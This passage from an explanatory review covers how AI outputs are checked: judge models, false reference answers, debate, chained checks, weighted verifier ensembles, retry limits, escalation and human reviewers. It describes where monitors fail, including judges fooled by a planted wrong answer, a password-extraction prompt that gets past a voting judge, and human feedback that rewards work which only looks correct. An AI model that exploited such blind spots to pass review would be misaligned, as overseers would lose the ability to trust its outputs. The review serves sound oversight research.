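| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3% | 92% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 62% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 26% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 46% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 16% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 10% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 18% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 4% | 0.844 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught nearly every flawed solution, but only because it flagged nearly all solutions. Claude Fable 5 was much more useful. About 45% of all solutions contained an error, compared with about 19% of those it accepted. Finding the exact mistake was harder. On average, the reviewers correctly identified the first false step in only 26% of flawed solutions, and this fell to 20% when they saw the solutions one step at a time.

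The labels are uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The physicists and the models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

Of the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, 22 still contained a valid argument for the answer. In eight of them, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven, the false claim was a side remark, and in another seven, a calculation was wrong but the result didn't depend on it. The remaining two solutions had no valid argument. One question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when the player adds a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument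 was about the amplitude instead of the frequency.

Developers often give a reviewer the reference answer to make checking easier. In this study, doing so raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Part of the gain came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions. The reviewers also caught more flawed solutions, but only among those with wrong answers, where they could detect the mismatch without following the physics. For the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, the share that reviewers flagged fell by 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888, higher than the average reviewer with the reference answer, even though it would have missed all 24 of these solutions.

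Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the reviewers false reference answers. For each of 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own answer as known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the reviewers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. Even the best reviewer, Claude Fable 5, flagged 19% of them with a false reference answer, down from 83% with none.

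In 177 cases, a reviewer had found the exact first error without help. When given the false reference answer, reviewers still passed the solution in 98 of these cases, compared with two when given the true answer. Pairing 50 sound solutions with wrong reference answers also raised flagging by 58 points, and most of the new flags were on a correct step in the middle of the solution.

Reference answers are also sometimes wrong without any tampering. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected these answers in the questions they kept, but a developer who trusts the published answers would train or grade a reviewer with the wrong ones included. A model may then pass review by reproducing a wrong answer. Developers who want to know whether a reviewer can follow an argument should therefore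 test it without the reference answer.

Two of the reviewers also judged work from their own model families. Neither consistently favoured it, but the samples were too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two or more models criticise each other's answers, and a judge or a vote settles the result. Debaters are meant to point out flaws that the judge would have missed. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped judges answer questions about short stories they hadn't read, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

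The physics study is another favourable sign. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each solution, GPT-5.5 attacked the labels, and Claude replied and later gave a final verdict. When the debate and the physicists both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. In a small pilot, pairs of human annotators chose the same step 43% of the time. Part of the disagreement clearly came from the difficulty of the task, but the pilot used different solutions, so this doesn't show that the debate was better than a physicist.

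In one test, debate between copies of a language model was less accurate than a simple majority vote. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems for two rounds, using nine responses per problem, and the copies reached the right answer 83.0% of the time. A majority vote over nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share the same misconceptions, so they may not catch each other's mistakes. A debater with a persuasive wrong argument can also talk the others out of a right answer, which can't happen in a vote because each answer is produced separately.

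## Combining checks and choosing among many attempts

No single check catches every error, so developers often combine several. They can run the checks in sequence and accept only outputs that pass them all, or merge the results into one score and use it to pick the best of many attempts. Either way, combining checks helps more when they miss different errors.

### Checks in sequence

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of errors, and a system accepts only outputs that all three accept. If they miss errors independently, a wrong output has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of passing.

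Now suppose that 5% of errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because the checkers are judge models that share a misconception. Each checker still misses 20% of errors overall, so its miss rate $m$ on the visible errors must satisfy

$$0.05 + 0.95\,m = 0.20, \qquad m \approx 0.158$$

Together, the three checkers then miss

$$0.05 + 0.95\,m^3 \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4% of errors, almost seven times as many as before. Testing each checker alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because its own miss rate is 20% in both cases.

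| Checks that an output must pass | Errors missed | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.8% | 14% |
| Three with a shared 5% blind spot | 5.4% | 14% |
| Those three and a fourth with the same blind spot | 5.1% | 19% |
| Those three and an independent check that misses 50% | 2.7% | 19% |

Adding checkers with the same blind spot can never bring the miss rate below 5%, but adding a much weaker check of a different kind halves it. If three judge models already review refund decisions, a short program that compares each refund with the purchase price is probably more useful than a fourth judge.

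The last column assumes that each check rejects 5% of correct outputs, independently of the others. Because one rejection is enough to reject an output, ten such checks would reject 40% of correct outputs. With three independent checks, accepting any output that passes at least two would cut false alarms from 14% to 0.7%, but would raise the miss rate from 0.8% to 10.4%.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers does the most damage when the system gets only one attempt. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a coding agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified problems with one attempt each. The agent solved 25.1% when the system submitted only the patches that a reviewing model rated at least 50% likely to be right. Using no filter worked best with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. The solve rate counts a rejected patch as no better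 than a wrong one, so a filter may still be worthwhile where wrong patches do damage.

Adding a different kind of check doesn't always catch more errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict program with a small judge model on 400 mathematical responses. The program used algebra to compare each final answer with a reference. The judge accepted every response that the program accepted, plus another 59, so requiring both to accept would have given the same verdicts as the program alone.

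A judge was more useful for rechecking responses that the program had rejected. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, about 68% of the responses it accepted but the program rejected were either correct answers that the program couldn't read or match, or responses to questions with a faulty reference answer.

### Picking the best of many attempts

A system can generate many answers, have several checkers score each one, and return the answer with the highest combined score. A plain average gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one. Choosing better weights requires knowing how accurate each checker is, which normally takes a large set of answers already marked correct or incorrect.

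Weaver, a method first released in June 2025, estimates accuracy mostly from how often the checkers agree. Suppose that checkers A, B and C make independent errors and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the accuracies of A and B, and $g_{AB}$ is how often they agree, then

$$2g_{AB} - 1 = (2x_A - 1)(2x_B - 1)$$

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the left-hand sides for the three pairs are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives

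$$(2x_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 60% for C, although nobody has marked a single answer. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit the data equally well, so the method also has to assume that most checkers are better than chance.

Real checkers may be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones, so Weaver estimates how often each checker accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. This requires the overall share of right answers, which Weaver estimates from labels for about 1% of the test set. It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. In the example, an acceptance from A multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), one from B by 4 and one from C by 1.5. If B and C accept an answer and A rejects it, the three votes together multiply the odds by 4 × 1.5 / 9, or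 0.67, so A's rejection outweighs the other two votes.

Shared errors distort these estimates. If B and C tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, so the calculation overestimates their accuracy and underestimates A's.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested Weaver with 33 open models as checkers, including judge models and reward models, a kind of trained verifier. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four test sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the majority vote was right 72.2% of the time, and Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time. At least one of the 100 answers was right on 91.9% of questions, so Weaver found most of the right answers that voting missed.

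Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes far more computation than counting votes. The researchers therefore trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, did without labels altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. It turns each checker's scores into accept-or-reject votes, choosing cut-offs that make the checkers' errors look as independent as possible.
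2. From the votes of pairs and trios of checkers, it estimates each checker's accuracy and the share of right answers.
3. It uses these estimates to give each answer a provisional probability of being right, fits a weighted score to those probabilities, and returns the answer with the highest score.

The first step needs no labels because independent errors produce a measurable pattern in the votes. For a given checker, the ratio between a three-way and a two-way measure of how votes vary together should be the same whichever two other checkers it is grouped with. FUSE picks the cut-offs that make this ratio vary least. An older method that assumed independence did worse than a plain average in seven of ten tests.

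Lee and colleagues ran both methods on Weaver's data and on two harder tests, and gave Weaver labels for 5% of the questions. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer. The first three rows use answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Random pick | Majority vote | Plain average of scores | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 78.0% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
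| GPQA (science) | 42.9% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | – | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| IMO Shortlist (olympiad problems) | 53.3% | 57.7% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

On the first three tests, most of the gain over voting came from using checkers at all. Weighting the checkers improved on a plain average by 0.4 to 6.7 percentage points. On the olympiad problems, where nine checkers of similar quality made nearly independent errors, weighting gave no improvement over a plain average.

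Humanity's Last Exam is the most relevant test for strong models, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the answers and the seven checkers included GPT-5.2. The questions were near the limit of what the best models could do. The researchers kept only those with at least one right answer among the 50 attempts, so a perfect method would have scored 100%. FUSE, which combines the checkers' judgements, beat a random pick by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance with 649 questions.

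Weaver's result on GPQA is also uncertain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1%, but Lee and colleagues got 66.4% from Weaver, even though random picks and majority votes scored the same on both teams' data. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores on 646 GPQA questions and got about 43%, less than the 46–49% he got by accepting or rejecting answers with a single judge call. Differences in the questions or settings may explain these gaps, but a developer shouldn't assume that a score that works well in mathematics will work in science.

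### The limit on retrying

An approach that uses less compute is to generate one answer at a time and stop when one passes a check. Each retry makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and the check accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$ (its miss rate). An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability $pa$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $(1-p)b$. Otherwise the system discards the answer and tries again with the same chances. Whichever attempt finally passes, the accepted answer is right with probability

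$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With $p$ = 0.3, $a$ = 0.95 and $b$ = 0.1, this is 0.285 / 0.355, or 80%. With $p$ = 0.8 it is 97%. The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most $N$ attempts is this ceiling times the chance that something passes, as Iyengar shows:

$$S_N = \frac{pa}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pa + (1-p)b$$

For the weaker generator, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
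|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| No limit | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |

A model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, with no check, would do better than this one with unlimited retries. If the check never accepts wrong answers, $b$ is zero and the ceiling is 100%, which is why retrying works so well with Lean proofs.

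The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model has a 90% chance of success on a quarter of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 30%, and 80% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are still right. But most of the easy questions get an accepted answer on that attempt, so about 95% of the questions left are hard. Only 61% of the answers accepted on the second attempt are right, and on later attempts the figure approaches 51%. With unlimited retries, 63% of all accepted answers are right, compared with 80% if every question were equally hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly derives that a larger share of accepted answers is wrong on problems that are harder for the model.

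Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, accepted at ICLR 2026). Models wrote short Python programs, and the researchers checked them with the original benchmark tests. They then ran the larger EvalPlus test sets to find accepted programs that were wrong. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

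The researchers also calculated when a system should stop retrying. They gave one point for accepting a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a penalty for accepting an incorrect one. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though the scoring did not penalize extra attempts.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B helps explain why. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. An accepted program is therefore wrong about 4% of the time on an easy task and 63% on a hard one. If the first few programs fail the tests, the task is probably hard, so the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong than right.

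These experiments used older models and short coding tasks, and the risk grew much faster with retries for some models than for others. But the ceiling applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers.

The finding about weaker models is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' result that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Weaker models make so many more errors that they can still have a higher residual error rate. Iyengar's reanalysis of the released data found that the original HumanEval tests missed 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. At those miss rates, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

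A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure $b$ again. Adjusting the cut-off may be enough when the check gives a score, but pass-or-fail tests have no cut-off to adjust. Iyengar found that, at a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a stronger Llama model than from a weaker one. The pattern disappeared when he set the cut-off separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed.

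### Voting on every attempt

To raise the ceiling, a system needs a check that separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. In August 2026, Watts and Sokol proposed doing this with votes in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their method, which they call repeated checking with regeneration, several runs of a judge model vote on each output, and the system generates a new one unless at least $k$ of the $n$ votes are approvals. If the votes are independent, Condorcet's formula for majority votes gives the chance that an output passes, with the sum starting at $k$ approvals instead of a majority.

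In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. A single vote approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, so retrying until one vote approved would give right answers about 68% of the time. With at least three approvals out of six, the formula gives pass rates of 95% and 11%, which raises the ceiling to about 85%. (The paper states a threshold of four, but its predictions match its formulas only with three.)

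In the experiment, 84.4% of 1,000 accepted answers were right. Each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

The other test used a customer-service chatbot with a secret password and a prompt designed to extract it. Of the chatbot's 1,137 responses, 168 (15%) were unsafe. Voting reduced the unsafe share to 3.2% of accepted responses and rejected only one safe response. But it let through 19% of the unsafe responses, compared with the roughly 8% expected from the average approval rate if the judge's votes on the same response were independent. Some unsafe responses probably fooled the judge much more often than others.

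Watts and Sokol extrapolate that a failure rate of one in a trillion is possible at 109 to 160 times the cost of unchecked output. Their proof assumes that the output the judge approves most often is a good one. If the judge approves some bad output more often than any good one, a stricter threshold makes the system more likely to return that bad output. A small trial can't rule this out, since a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing a bad output that occurs once in 1,000.

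Extra votes help only if they increase acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones. Iyengar tested this by drawing votes at random from eight judge models. On MATH-500, a majority of nine votes accepted 2.6% more of the right answers than a single vote, but also 5.2% more of the wrong ones, and the success rate hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers had the approval of at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, nine votes accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one vote, and the success rate rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts.

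The best combination therefore varies from task to task. Iyengar recommends measuring the generator and the checks on a small set of marked examples before deciding how many answers to generate and how many votes to collect. In each of his main tests, a planner that did this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or the most votes, each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test.

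### Ordering checks and escalating doubtful cases

If an output must pass every check, the order of the checks affects how much compute they use but not which outputs the system accepts. Suppose a set of tests uses 1 unit of compute per output and rejects 30% of outputs, while a model review uses 10 units and rejects 20%. Running the tests first uses an average of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 units per output, while running the review first uses 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8. If each check's rejection rate is about the same on outputs that have passed the others, the most efficient order starts with the check that has the lowest ratio of compute to rejection rate. Voting can also stop early, once enough votes approve or too few remain to reach the threshold.

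Under an escalation rule, a lightweight checker scores every output, and the system accepts those with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a stronger checker. If the lightweight check uses 1 unit of resources and the stronger one uses 20, escalating 20% of outputs uses an average of 5 units per output, which is 75% less than using the stronger check on everything. If 95% of outputs escalate, the average rises to 20 units and the saving disappears.

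*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one such system, whose developers reported 70–80% lower costs than using a full judge model for every case, with less than a 2% loss of accuracy. According to the survey, 90–100% of cases can escalate if the cheap checker does little better than guessing.

Escalation depends on the cheap checker having low confidence when it is wrong, because errors made with high confidence never reach the stronger checker. A second model may also miss these errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which three low-priced judge models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by JEV, a fast model used as the first judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), escalation matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost on seven sets of grading tasks, but the largest gain in accuracy over the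 best single judge was under 4 points. The savings from escalation are therefore better established than any improvement in accuracy.

A stricter checker can also use up the savings. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small model answer difficult mathematics problems and escalated every answer that a checker rejected. GPT-4o-mini, used as the checker, accepted 42% of the wrong answers. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of them, but it escalated 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, so about one in five of the answers it escalated must have been right.

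The same study shows why developers shouldn't use a system's own checker to estimate how many errors the system delivers. On school mathematics problems, the researchers repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections to its rejected answers, which made it worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, but the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run by a small company, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But a checker's estimate always leaves out the errors the checker accepts, so a developer has to check a random sample of accepted outputs, including those with high scores, against an independent source.

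## People as the last check

After automated checks run, people can review a sample of the accepted outputs and deal with the flagged ones. They also judge what no specification covers, such as whether a clinical note will be useful to the next doctor.

### What automated checks leave to reviewers

A reviewer of flagged outputs sees errors far more often than a reviewer of accepted ones. In the earlier example, with 20 wrong outputs per 1,000 and a 10% miss rate, about one in four flagged outputs was wrong, compared with about one in 470 accepted outputs.

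A person asked to check a doubtful case may not judge it independently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

Specialists can also follow a wrong AI answer. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists carried out 920 reviews with AI help and missed 35 diagnoses. The AI was also wrong in 19 of these. All 19 came from six cases, and in four of them, pathologists found the cancer when they reviewed slides without the AI. The AI's confidence was low in all six cases, so an escalation rule could have sent them to a person, but a person was already reviewing them with the AI's answer in view.

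Work without a clear specification may be even harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that reviewers will struggle to catch errors in AI-written research because these may not resemble human errors. Training on human feedback also rewards work that looks correct to people. This is an argument about likely errors, not a measurement of how often reviewers miss them.

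### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a visual search experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

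The total number of misses still falls. Over 10,000 trials, those rates would give 350 misses among 5,000 targets in the first case and 30 among 100 in the second. Misses become about 12 times rarer when targets become 50 times rarer.

One explanation is that people become more inclined to answer "nothing there". Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion. They also raised fewer false alarms than when cancerous cells were common. Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the miss rate, as Condorcet's formula predicts when voters are wrong more often than right.

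In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the effect to AI, arguing that highly accurate output can be harder to verify because its errors are so rare. But finding a shape in an image is a different task from judging whether a paragraph is true, so the effect may not carry over. A direct test would have people review sets of AI output that contain the same kinds of error at different rates.

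*Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran a similar test on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing company financial figures. In the prompt, each lookup would take 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking every line would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when the prompt gave a higher error rate. A person who reasoned the same way would check less as errors became rarer, and so would miss a larger share of them without being careless.

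The closest evidence on human reviewers is about how visible errors are rather than how rare they are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed the automated checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them, which is the kind of defect that reaches a human reviewer after automated checks have run. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

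### Supervising a system that rarely fails

According to Dissanayake and colleagues, Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and reduces the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research found that reliable automation can also make people complacent, so they monitor it less closely. A supervisor may therefore be less likely to notice a rare failure and less able to deal with it.

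In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users, one user said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) cite similar evidence from medicine, which suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it.

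People can make worse decisions when the AI they use is better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using higher-quality AI. The study's term for this was "falling asleep at the wheel".

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

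Each participant answered seven questions. Those with AI access could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

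| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Without the chatbot, participants got 54% of the questions wrong. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If it had no effect on people who didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points among those who did. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

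Across the three experiments, people adopted 73.2% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them. They rejected another 19.7% and answered correctly, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the question wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking more were less likely to.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per question reduced accuracy, but people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). In the pooled analysis, however, surrender was more common under time pressure.

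Rewards combined with feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. Many reviewers at work aren't told which errors they missed.

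These experiments show that people can accept a wrong answer even when they are free to reject it and able to work out the right one. However, the experiments don't test rare errors, and the participants were solving puzzles, not reviewing finished work.

### Code review when output doubles

Workplace data can show how review changes as AI output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

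Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. Some of that rise may not have been due to AI. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from adopting and using the tools is 1.46 times.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
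| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell six points. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

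One reading is that quality held, perhaps because automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature. People also scrutinized AI-written code. It received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

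Alternatively, people may have examined less and missed more defects. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a low revert rate may partly reflect less scrutiny. Lenient review would also keep the merge rate high, so that rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

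The data are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Experienced engineers could check for these problems by re-examining a random sample of changes from before and after the rollout, without knowing which period each change came from.

Evidence from other projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI projects from 224 organisations, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. In contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review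 conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. These last two findings can both be true because an analysis of review conversations leaves out code that nobody reviewed.

### Seeded errors, audits and visible evidence

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to remove it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

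Epping and colleagues tested a similar approach on a platform where people label medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. A company could seed a reviewer's queue with known errors in the same way, then remove them before anyone used the outputs. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for AI-written text or code.

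Planted errors also measure how much reviewers miss. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. A company that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

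Random audits can find errors that automated checks never flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. Even an AI that caught every error it could detect would miss other kinds, but ordinary review of unflagged cases could find them. The simulation doesn't show how many of those errors real auditors would notice.

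Audits need large samples when errors are rare. If 300 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the residual error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is 0.2%, a sample of that size has a 55% chance of containing no errors.

Auditors miss errors too, but they can correct for this by seeding the outputs with known errors and measuring how many they catch. Suppose they find four real errors in 2,000 accepted outputs and catch 60% of the seeded ones. The estimated number of real errors is then 4 / 0.6, or about seven, which raises the estimated error rate from 0.2% to 0.33%. The correction works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

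Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Showing a quotation from the source beside each claim might work better, because reviewers could compare the two directly, but it wouldn't reveal what the output had left out.

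Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The pathology results suggest that this would prevent some errors, since pathologists working alone found cancers that others using the AI missed. Recording a separate judgement means doing the work twice, so it makes most sense where a single missed error could do serious harm.

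## Factual errors across model generations

If a model makes fewer errors, these checks have fewer to catch. Factual questions are a good way to look for a decline in errors, because testers have put the same questions to many generations of models. But a model can give fewer wrong answers either because its knowledge has improved or because it declines to answer more often, and a useful measure has to separate the two.

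### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and a filter kept only difficult ones. Models answer without web search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

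One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct ("24.8"), partially correct ("25"), incorrect ("28.0") or not attempted ("I'm not certain"). If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

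$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

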